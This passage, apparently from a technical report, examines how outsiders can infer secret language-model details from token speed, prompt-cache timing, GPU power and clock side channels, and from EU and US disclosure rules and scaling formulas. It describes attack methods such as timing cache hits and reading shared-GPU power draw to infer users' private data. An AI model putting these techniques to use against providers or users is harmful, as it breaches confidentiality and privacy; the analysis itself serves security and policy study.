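Wang and colleagues used such differences to extract complete secret keys from two implementations of an encryption method called SIKE. They only had to send requests to the server and time its answers, which took 36 hours for one implementation and 89 for the other. The attack targeted a key that the server used repeatedly. Small changes in clock speed would be much harder to isolate in a language-model service because its batches are mixed and its replies vary in length. Gao and colleagues recovered network structure from clock frequency, but their program ran on the same machine and read the frequency directly.

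Frequency changes can also leak information between partitions of a GPU. *Veiled Pathways* describes a channel that uses frequency scaling in a GPU's memory, even though MIG gives each instance its own part of that memory. An operator can remove the timing difference by fixing the clock at a speed the chip can sustain under any load, but this prevents the chip from running faster on lighter work. Anyone with a power sensor would still see the difference in power draw.

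### What dedicated machines and confidential computing leave visible

A developer can avoid co-tenants by renting a whole server, but then has to pay for any capacity it doesn't use. It needs the whole server because customers with separate GPUs in one server may still share the links between those GPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) covers side channels in Nvidia's version of these links. *Spy in the GPU-box* suggests that operators could detect such attacks by monitoring link traffic and memory access patterns.

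Even on a dedicated server, the cloud company controls the machine and may be able to read the model's weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in an isolated environment that the cloud company's software can't read. The hardware also produces cryptographic evidence of which code is running. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that Nvidia's H100 extends this protection to GPU memory, which holds the weights during inference. The alternative, computing directly on encrypted data, is 100 to 10,000 times slower, which they consider impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters.

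Confidential computing doesn't change how long a computation takes or how much electricity it uses. The operator can still see when the machine is busy, how many GPUs it uses and how much data goes in and out. Wang and Oswald (2024) note in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that GPUs tend to give off stronger physical signals than ordinary processors because they use more power. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during token-by-token generation as an open problem.

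Nvidia plans to let customers combine confidential computing with MIG, and claims in its documents that the hardware mitigates attacks through the cache. Cheng Gu and colleagues could not test this combination because Nvidia had not yet released the driver for it. Until Nvidia releases the driver, each confidential environment needs at least one whole GPU, which also keeps other customers off that GPU.

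### An upper limit from token speed

All these defences protect the machine, but a paying customer can always measure how fast replies arrive. For language models, that speed depends on the number of active parameters.

The active parameters sit in the GPU's main memory, because even an H100's L2 cache holds only 50 megabytes, and the GPU has to read them again to write each new token. Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe this phase as limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the chip can read per second. One stream of text therefore can't arrive faster than the chips can read the active parameters:

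active parameters × bytes per parameter ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ tokens per second

Suppose a customer receives 100 tokens per second from a model that runs on eight H100 chips, each with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Together the chips can read 26.8 terabytes per second, or 268 gigabytes per token. At one byte per parameter, the model has at most 268 billion active parameters.

The calculation has to use the speed of a single reply. When a provider processes many requests together, its chips read the weights once to produce one token for each request, so the total output can be many times higher, even though each reply still gains only one token per reading. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests may need other experts. The chips must then read more data, so the true number of active parameters falls further below the limit.

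Network delays, queues and computation can only slow the text down, so they raise the customer's upper limit on active parameters without making it false. The limit can be far above the true number. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and at one byte each, the same eight chips could in theory generate 724 tokens per second. If a provider served it at 100 tokens per second, the customer's limit would be 268 billion, about seven times the true number.

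An observer who starts with a range of 10 billion to 1 trillion active parameters gains about 0.5 bits from the 268 billion limit. At 500 tokens per second, the limit would be 54 billion and the gain would be about 1.5 bits, so a faster service reveals more about the number of active parameters.

The customer also has to guess several facts about the provider's hardware and software. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results for the same 100 tokens per second:

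| Assumption | Most active parameters possible |
|---|---|
| Eight chips, one byte per parameter | 268 billion |
| Two bytes per parameter | 134 billion |
| Half a byte per parameter | 536 billion |
| Sixteen chips | 536 billion |
| Eight chips that each hold some of the layers and work in turn | 33.5 billion |
| Three tokens for each reading of the weights | 804 billion |

If the chips work in turn, only one reads weights for a given token at a time, so the reply gets the bandwidth of a single chip. A customer who doesn't know the arrangement has to assume that all eight read at once. Some companies use chips that keep the weights in much faster memory next to the computing units, and a limit calculated for H100s would be wrong for those.

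The model must also read stored results from the earlier part of the conversation. If it reads 20 gigabytes of these per token, the limit in the first row drops from 268 to 248 billion parameters. A customer who doesn't know the amount can ignore it, and the higher limit remains valid.

A provider can weaken the inference by sending text more slowly. At 50 tokens per second, the limit doubles to 536 billion and the gain falls to 0.2 bits, but a 500-token reply takes ten seconds instead of five. Sending the tokens in larger groups would hide the gaps between them, though a customer could still calculate the average speed by dividing the length of a long reply by the time it took.

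### How speculative decoding breaks the limit

The last row of the table describes speculative decoding, a method of speeding up replies. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, so it can produce several tokens each time it reads its weights.

If a model produces three tokens per pass on average, a customer who receives 100 tokens per second is getting the output of only about 33 passes per second. The chips could read 804 gigabytes in each pass, so the model could have 804 billion active parameters at one byte each. A customer who applied the ordinary formula would conclude that it had at most 268 billion, which could be far too low. The corrected formula multiplies the right-hand side by the average number of tokens per pass, which providers rarely publish.

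Speculative decoding also affects the timing of replies. Easy passages arrive faster because the small model guesses them correctly more often. Carlini and Nasr, cited in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), used the delays between packets to infer the content of such replies. A customer might recognise speculative decoding from these changes in speed. The safest rate to use in the formula is then the slowest steady one, on text that the small model predicts badly, because it comes closest to one token per pass.

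### What cached prompts revealed about one architecture

Language models process the whole prompt before they write the first token. If many prompts begin with the same text, a provider can save work by storing the results for that text and reusing them. This is called prompt caching, and it makes the first token arrive sooner.

Chenchen Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers of commercial models in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, then compared response times for new prompts that shared the first 95 percent with those for entirely new prompts. Each test used 250 timings of each kind, and they counted only differences that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests. They detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers, so a customer could infer from a fast reply that someone else had recently sent a prompt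 with the same beginning.

One of the models was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI had published nothing about its architecture. Such models are mainly encoders or decoders. In an encoder, every token's representation depends on the whole text, so a new ending changes the results for the beginning and the provider can't reuse them. In a decoder, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

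The model responded faster to texts that began the same way as earlier ones but ended differently. The numbers it returned changed with the ending, so OpenAI was not just resending a stored answer. Chenchen Gu and colleagues concluded that the model is a decoder, provided that it is a transformer. If it was equally likely beforehand to be a decoder or not, the finding provides one bit of information.

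The numbers in fast responses differed from the usual ones by about 0.0001 to 0.00001, which led the researchers to suspect that OpenAI stored the cached results at a lower numerical precision. Some slow responses contained a third version of the numbers, perhaps because they came from a different type of GPU. The researchers had no way to confirm either explanation.

The researchers did not learn the models' sizes from the timings. They tested Llama models of several sizes at one provider, Fireworks, and found no clear relationship between size and how easily they could recognise a cached prompt. They also did not detect caching at DeepSeek from the timings, even though the company reported in its replies that it had used its cache.

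At least five providers made changes after Chenchen Gu and colleagues contacted them, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache among customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between November and December 2025 and found that all three kept separate caches for separate accounts. Sending requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to many providers, partly or completely undid this separation because OpenRouter used its own account with each provider for all its customers.

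Separate caches protect other customers' prompts but not the architecture, since someone can run the test on an embedding model with prompts from a single account. Fahey still detected caching within one account at all three providers. To hide the architecture, Chenchen Gu and colleagues suggest that a provider stop caching or delay fast replies until they look like slow ones. With delays, the provider still saves computation, but customers no longer get faster replies. Delays would also achieve little if the provider reported the number of cached tokens or charged less for them. OpenAI does both, discounting cached tokens by 90 percent on its recent models.

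### Timing in models with a recurrent state

An ordinary transformer stores results from earlier tokens and reads them back to write each new one, so it slows down as a conversation gets longer. Some newer language models replace part of this store with a recurrent state, a block of numbers that the model updates with each token and that stays the same size. A customer might therefore be able to recognise such a model by comparing its speed in short and long conversations, although these models usually keep some ordinary layers, and changes in server load could hide the effect.

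These models can also reuse what they computed for the beginning of a prompt, because their state at any point depends only on earlier text. A test like the one on OpenAI's embedding model therefore couldn't distinguish them from decoder transformers.

Fu and colleagues target users' private information in experiments on models whose architecture the attacker already knows. One model combines a recurrent state with a mixture of experts. A user's earlier messages change the state, and the state affects which experts the model uses later, even when the new text is the same for everyone. When the model processes several conversations together, one whose history is less similar to the others' brings more experts into use, so the computation takes longer.

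Fu and colleagues ran this model in a MIG instance on an A100 and repeated the same public text many times. They used an ordinary account on the machine to read the power draw of the whole GPU, and timed each run by the drop in power at its end. Runs lasted roughly half a minute, and those with a private history took about one second longer on average than control runs. The researchers used these differences to estimate the ages of 60 fictional authors, with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for a guess that ignored the measurements.

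The same variation makes it harder to infer a mixture-of-experts model's size from its speed, since two requests of equal length can take different amounts of time. Fu and colleagues recommend that cloud companies treat a GPU's total power draw as customers' private data. Hiding the power readings would stop someone with an ordinary account from timing runs this way, but the additional experts would still add time. A customer could try to measure that delay directly by timing the replies, though a single request would account for only a small part of the one-second difference.

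## What the reporting rules ask for, and who sees the answers

The European Union's AI Office can demand a model's parameter count, training compute and training energy, each to two significant figures, but the public has no right to see any of them. California's and New York's AI laws require none of these figures. The EU already collects data centres' yearly electricity use, and the United States plans to.

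### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and work inside many products. The company that puts such a model on the market, called its provider, must prepare technical documentation for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training time and energy consumption, and the computing resources used to train it. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources.

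Annex XII lists what the provider must tell downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. People who only chat with the model have no right to this information. The list includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, but not its training compute or energy use.

The public gets a summary of the training data. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes template for suppliers of general AI models*, providers have to name the main data collections they used and say where these came from, partly so that copyright holders can check whether their works were included.

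Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the Annex XI and XII documentation if they publish the weights and information about the architecture, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Anyone can count the parameters of such a model, but its training compute and energy use may remain unpublished.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

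Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality agreement that gives adequate protection.

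### What the systemic-risk list reveals

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training AI21's model took about one-seventeenth of that. A provider must notify the Commission, with evidence, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission therefore learns something about the training compute of the largest models without asking.

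The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A model's appearance on the list suggests that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute, based on other criteria such as their capabilities or number of users.

If a model is listed because of its compute, an observer who knew only that it was trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP would learn one bit from the listing. Most observers would already assume that a leading developer's flagship model used more than 10^25 FLOP, so they would learn nothing from its listing. A model's absence from the list is weaker evidence, since a provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

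### The Model Documentation Form, field by field

The Act lists the facts providers must document but doesn't specify how precisely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), part of a code that independent experts drafted, specifies the precision. The Commission offers the chapter for download with a form that providers can fill in.

Signing the code is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but can document its model in another way. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

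Six items in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* call for numbers about the model's size, training or computation. In the table, "customers" means downstream providers.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Amount of training, testing and validation data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
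| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days for each type of chip, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Training compute, in FLOP | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training energy, in megawatt-hours | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Computation for a benchmark inference task, in FLOP | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

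Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most about 5 percent, and rounding to one changes it by at most about a third. Reporting only the order of magnitude is much coarser. If a provider records 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP as 10^25, a national authority can't distinguish it from a training run that used three times as much.

The ranges for total parameters are uneven. The 50 to 100 billion and 500 billion to 1 trillion ranges each span a factor of two, while the 100 to 500 billion range spans a factor of five. All models above 1 trillion share one open-ended range, so customers learn least about the size of the largest models. For training time, the ranges are less than one month, one to three months, three to six months, and more than six months.

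National authorities get figures for training energy and inference computation that are as precise as the AI Office's, but only rough figures for parameters and training compute. They may be able to use the precise figures to narrow down the rough ones. The form has no field for the number of active parameters, but the benchmark inference figure can be used to estimate it.

The remaining fields are mostly descriptions. The word counts are recommendations.

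| Field | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Names of the provider and the model, release dates, and any earlier model it was built from | Both authorities and customers |
| Evidence that the model is authentic | Both authorities |
| Architecture (20 words) | Both authorities and customers |
| Main design specifications (100 words) | Both authorities |
| Types of input and output | Both authorities and customers |
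| Maximum input size | AI Office and customers |
| Distribution channels and licence | Both authorities, with a separate version for customers |
| Other available assets, such as training data or code | AI Office and customers |
| Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses (200 words), and suitable or unsuitable AI systems (300 words) | Both authorities and customers |
| Technical means of integration, required hardware and required software (100 words each) | Customers |
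| Training process (400 words) and reasons for the main design choices (200 words) | Both authorities |
| Types of data and where they came from | Both authorities and customers |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data (300 words), and its scope (200 words) | Both authorities |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data (300 words) | Both authorities and customers |
| Checks for unsuitable data sources (400 words) and for biases (200 words) | Both authorities |
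| How the provider measured training compute, training energy and inference computation | Both authorities |

A provider may use the 20 words on architecture to disclose little more than that the model is a transformer. The 100 words on design specifications could include the numbers of layers and experts, but the form calls only for basic insight into the design, so providers can largely choose how much to reveal.

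A provider that has modified someone else's general-purpose model must name that model to its customers in one line of this form. Customers can therefore learn the model's family by reading the form, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues needed power readings from the same GPU to identify a model's family.

### When providers hand the figures over

Providers must give customers the part of the form meant for them without waiting for a request. Authorities get their part only when the AI Office asks for it, either on its own initiative or on behalf of a national authority. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for the authority's task at that time.

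Most of the precise figures therefore stay with the provider until someone needs them. Since no regulator automatically receives every provider's completed form, a single leak or theft would be less likely to expose the whole industry. Because requests are limited, an authority may also hold one figure without the others it needs to interpret it.

A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if it can't make an estimate because its cloud company or hardware supplier hasn't given it critical information. It should then say what kind of information it lacks. Developers that rent their computing are the most likely to need this exemption, although those that know which chips they used, and for how long, can usually make a rough estimate.

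Two significant figures also don't guarantee that a number is accurate to within 5 percent. Providers might differ on whether to count the electricity for cooling, which could make a bigger difference than the rounding, or on whether to include failed training runs. The Act allows the Commission to standardise measurement through a delegated act, which is a binding supplement to the law. While no such act exists, the form requires providers to describe their own methods. An authority that compares two models' figures has to read those descriptions as well.

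For inference, providers report computation instead of energy, and they choose the task themselves. The form gives generating 100,000 tokens as an example of a task and 64 Nvidia A100 chips as an example of hardware. Anyone comparing two providers' results has to adjust for the tasks the providers chose.

### Data-centre reports in the EU

Rules about data centres cover whole sites, whatever their computers run. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres whose computing equipment has a total power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of about one kilowatt per chip, 500 H100s would reach that threshold. Operators first had to report by 15 September 2024, then by 15 May 2025, and now report every year on the previous calendar year.

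Operators file a separate report for every data centre, even when several stand on the same campus. Each report includes:

- the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date
- the power demand of the installed equipment
- the total energy use and, separately, the energy use of the computing equipment
- floor area, water use, waste heat and renewable energy
- the performance rating of the servers and the amount of storage
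- the volume of data that enters and leaves

Officials can calculate the site's PUE from the two energy figures. The report contains no information about AI models, and operators don't have to list their chips. Operators may calculate the server rating from a table of part numbers for ordinary processors, so the rating may reveal little about how many GPUs a site has.

A yearly total can also cover many jobs. A developer might train two models at the same site and serve a third there, and the report would contain only their combined electricity use. In a colocation data centre, where customers install their own servers, the operator adds up all the customers' electricity use. Readers can learn the most about a developer from the report when the developer has the whole site to itself and uses it for one large project.

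The Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. The public sees only totals and averages for each member state and for the EU as a whole. Article 5 requires officials to keep each data centre's figures confidential and classifies them as commercially sensitive under the EU's rules on access to documents and environmental information. Critics have since challenged this provision.

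The regulation's preamble, however, says that operators should publish the required information for each data centre as well as send it to the European database. The directive underlying the regulation does impose this duty, but it exempts information that EU or national law protects as a trade or business secret. Operators can invoke that exemption to withhold their figures.

Published national figures include the number of data centres, their total power demand, energy use and water use, and their average PUE. The Commission also publishes averages for each type and size of data centre, but it does so at the national level only if the category contains at least three data centres. The regulation sets no such minimum for the national totals. If only one data centre in a country reported, the national total for energy use would be that site's energy use. If two reported, each operator could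 work out the other's energy use by subtracting its own from the total.

The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so it includes both mid-sized commercial sites and AI campuses that draw a hundred times as much power. Someone who reads that a country has five data centres in this category learns very little about any one of them.

The regulation is the first phase of a rating scheme. The second is an energy label that would grade data centres from A to G, with the first labels due in August 2027. Each label would apply to an individual data centre, unlike the totals and averages in the public database.

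### Data-centre surveys in the United States

The United States has no equivalent database. Power companies typically report their sales to the federal government by customer type (residential, commercial, industrial and transport), so data centres don't appear separately, according to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency, has tried voluntary surveys. In an earlier pilot, it approached 50 data centres and received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). It tried again in March 2026 with three pilots, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA (2026) said in a press release that it had identified 196 companies in these areas and would ask each about at least one data centre.

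In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA (2026) said the questions covered annual electricity consumption, on-site power generation, PUE, cooling, "server metrics", and the building's type, age and size. No company had to answer all of them, because the agency chose a subset for each location. Tristan Abbey, the agency's head, wrote that it would run pilots in at least three more states and then develop a mandatory national survey.

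The EIA published its proposal for a national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. The survey would cover data centres designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, twice the EU's threshold. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours to prepare. The notice does not list the questions or say whether companies would have to answer, despite the plan in Abbey's letter. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the EIA intends to run the survey later that year.

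How much the answers would reveal depends on what happens to the server questions. If companies had to report the number and type of their chips as well as their electricity use, the EIA could estimate how heavily they use the chips.

The EIA would publish only aggregate results, under a 2018 law called CIPSEA. The law lets the agency use answers only for statistics and bars it from releasing them in identifiable form without the respondent's consent. Employees who break this rule can go to prison. Companies also receive a written pledge of confidentiality. The EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) shows that this practice predates the 2018 law. EU officials may use individual reports to plan policy, whereas CIPSEA bars the EIA from giving a company's answers to a regulator for enforcement.

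Confidentiality may not prevent objections. In 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are also data centres. Two mining companies sued and called the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, also sued, arguing in part that some questions asked for proprietary data. Utility Dive reports that the agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any answers it had collected. The proposal for data centres has a normal comment period, which removes the objection that the survey is rushed.

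Power companies may soon have to report on data centres too. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), on 1 December 2026 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which directs the EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, its yearly survey of the electricity industry. The EIA publishes much of the data from this form separately for each power company. If it published the new figures this way, the figure for a small power company with only one data centre among its customers would reveal that site's electricity use, even if the EIA protected the operator's own answers.

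According to the same report, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a rule for the area served by PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States. The rule requires power companies to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, which is meant for grid planners and operators. Fifty megawatts would power roughly 50,000 H100s, so most ordinary data centres would fall below the threshold.

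A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, would make much more information public. It would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that a 2024 version of the bill made reporting voluntary. The new version would penalise companies that don't report, but doesn't specify the size of the penalty. How much the public learned would depend largely on whether operators could claim that their electricity use is confidential, as they can in the EU.

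### American rules on models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model, covering details such as its intended uses and types of output. Developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to state how much compute or energy they used. New York's RAISE Act likewise focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

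Still, a report that SB 53 requires a developer to publish implies that the model's training took more than 10^26 operations. An observer can combine this with the EU's list. Suppose the observer knows only that a model's training compute was between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If the model is on the EU list because of its compute, and the developer sells it in California without an SB 53 report, the figure is probably between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The observer would gain about 1.6 bits of information. The inference would fail if the developer had ignored the Californian law or counted its compute differently.

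In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required more direct reports. Companies would have had to report to the bureau every quarter if they were training models with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The rule would also have covered owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

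Companies would have answered questions about their training runs, security and safety test results. The answers would have gone mainly to officials, because the Defense Production Act, on which the bureau relied, restricts the publication of confidential business information. The proposal carried out a 2023 executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the bureau issued a final rule.

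## Working back from a reported figure to the model

A reader can work out the product of a model's size and the amount of its training data from the developer's training-compute total, but not either one separately. A reader who knows roughly which chips the developer used can also estimate the compute from a training-energy total, to within about a factor of two. Of the figures in the EU's Model Documentation Form, the inference benchmark reveals the most about model size, because dividing it by the number of tokens gives the active parameter count. The per-prompt energy figures that companies publish reveal very little.

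### The formulas

Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains the six. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how each parameter should change then takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, as in the compute estimates for open models in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

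The energy for a training run follows from its compute:

energy ≈ (C ÷ achieved FLOP per joule) × PUE

A joule is one watt for one second, so a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. The formula must use the achieved rate because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and never sustain their peak speed.

Inference skips the work of adjusting parameters, so it needs only two operations:

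inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The token count includes both the prompt and the reply. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that its experiments on Llama 3.1 70B processed 1.56 billion tokens with 2.18 × 10^20 FLOP. Dividing the compute by twice the tokens gives 69.8 billion parameters. The same division for Llama 3.1 8B gives 8.0 billion. The researchers calculated the FLOP with a formula, so the match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the method on hardware measurements. A provider may well calculate the figure for the EU's form the same way, and a reader could then reverse the calculation just as exactly.

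All three formulas leave out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. The GPT-3 paper omits it because it typically takes less than 10 percent of the compute. NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for training Llama 3.1 405B on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 6.5 operations per parameter per token, 9 percent more than the rule gives. Attention takes a larger share of the compute when texts are much longer.

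### From energy to compute

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published both the model and its training figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The first formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the reported figure after rounding.

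On the model's information page, Meta reports 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips at 700 watts each. Multiplying the two gives about 21,600 megawatt-hours. Meta describes the 700 watts as peak power adjusted for PUE, although 700 watts is also the chip's rating before any adjustment.

A reader who knows the carbon intensity of the grid can also work out the energy used from the reported emissions. Meta reports 8,930 tons of CO2 equivalent for Llama 3.1 405B, based on the electricity grids it used, or 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The ratio is nearly the same for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models. Meta's other emissions figure accounts for its clean-energy purchases and is zero for all three models, so it can't be used to estimate energy.

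Converting energy back to compute requires the rate the chips achieved. Meta's paper gives about 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for the configuration with 16,384 GPUs. At 700 watts, that is 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so 21,600 megawatt-hours correspond to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 17 percent too high, probably because the GPU-hours include slower periods, such as restarts and fine-tuning, while the figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP covers only the main training run. Meta lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from GPU memory. Averaged over all the reported hours, each chip achieved about 340 trillion FLOP per second, or 35 percent of its peak of 989 trillion.

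Outsiders usually don't know the achieved rate. If they assume that H100s reach 30 to 50 percent of their peak, they get 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that contains the true figure. If they instead use the efficiency implied by AI21 Labs' 2024 disclosure, they get 1.7 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 40 to 55 percent too low. This may be because AI21 used less efficient chips or counted more of the overhead.

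Even when the exact type of chip is known, estimates of compute remain somewhat uncertain, because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice the compute from similar electricity use.

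### From compute to size

A reader who knows only the compute needs a rule about how developers balance size against data.

The best-known rule comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. For each compute budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The best size and the best amount of data grew at about the same rate as compute increased. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and the same compute budget.

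If D is 20 × N, the formula becomes:

C ≈ 120 × N², so N ≈ √(C ÷ 120)

For Llama 3.1 405B, assuming the Chinchilla ratio gives 563 billion parameters, 39 percent too many, because Meta trained the model on 38.5 tokens per parameter, almost twice that ratio. The size estimate depends on the square root of the ratio, so a ratio that is wrong by a factor of 1.9 makes the size wrong by a factor of only 1.4.

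Meta ran its own experiments with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP. Extrapolating from them to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP suggested that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, so Meta had not given up performance to get a smaller model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant only if loss falls at about the same rate with more parameters as with more data. Meta found that the best number of tokens grows slightly faster than the best number of parameters, so its ratio rises with the budget.

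A rival couldn't simply have copied Meta's rule, because the two constants printed in the paper don't reproduce Meta's prediction. For the same compute budget, they give 10.5 trillion tokens and 605 billion parameters, a worse estimate than the Chinchilla rule's.

The 20-to-1 ratio does much worse on other models whose size and data are public:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Size from the ratio | True size | Error |
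|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 5.8 × 10^23 | 69 billion | 280 billion | 4 times too small |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 51 billion | 175 billion | 3.4 times too small |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 563 billion | 405 billion | 1.4 times too large |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 77 billion | 8 billion | 10 times too large |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 120 billion | 8 billion | 15 times too large |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | 55 billion | 1.7 billion | 33 times too large |

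Gopher and GPT-3 date from before the Chinchilla results, when developers trained very large models on relatively little data. The small recent models are trained on a lot of data for their size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train a small model for longer than the optimum when it will serve many requests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Developers lose little performance by training a smaller model on more data. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) estimates how much a model's loss rises as the ratio of training tokens to parameters moves away from 20. By its formula, halving the size and doubling the data, with compute unchanged, raises the loss by about 1 percent. Meta found that this penalty shrinks as compute budgets grow. The developer's choice of size therefore depends heavily on how many requests it expects the model to serve, which an outsider can't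 infer from a compute total.

Suppose a reader knows that training a model took exactly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and believes that it used between 20 and 2,000 tokens per parameter. The model could then have anywhere from 56 billion to 563 billion parameters. For a reader who started with a range of 10 billion to 1 trillion, the exact compute figure provides one bit of information about size.

### How the form's exact fields sharpen its coarse ones

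The Model Documentation Form gives national authorities rough figures for size and compute, but precise ones for training energy and inference computation. If Llama 3.1 405B were a secret model and Meta had filled in the form with 100,000 tokens as its inference task, a national authority could receive these entries:

| Field | Entry | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
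| Training data | 2 × 10^13 tokens | 15 to 25 trillion |
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| Training energy | 22,000 megawatt-hours | 21,500 to 22,500 |
| Inference computation | 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP | 8.05 to 8.15 × 10^16 |

The inference entry reveals the parameter count that the size range would otherwise hide. Dividing 8.1 × 10^16 by 100,000 tokens and by two gives 405 billion parameters, and the rounding allows only 403 to 408 billion. This adds about 7 bits of information to the size range. An authority that didn't know whether Meta had counted attention might allow another 10 percent for it, which would widen the estimate to 366 to 408 billion and reduce the gain to almost 4 bits.

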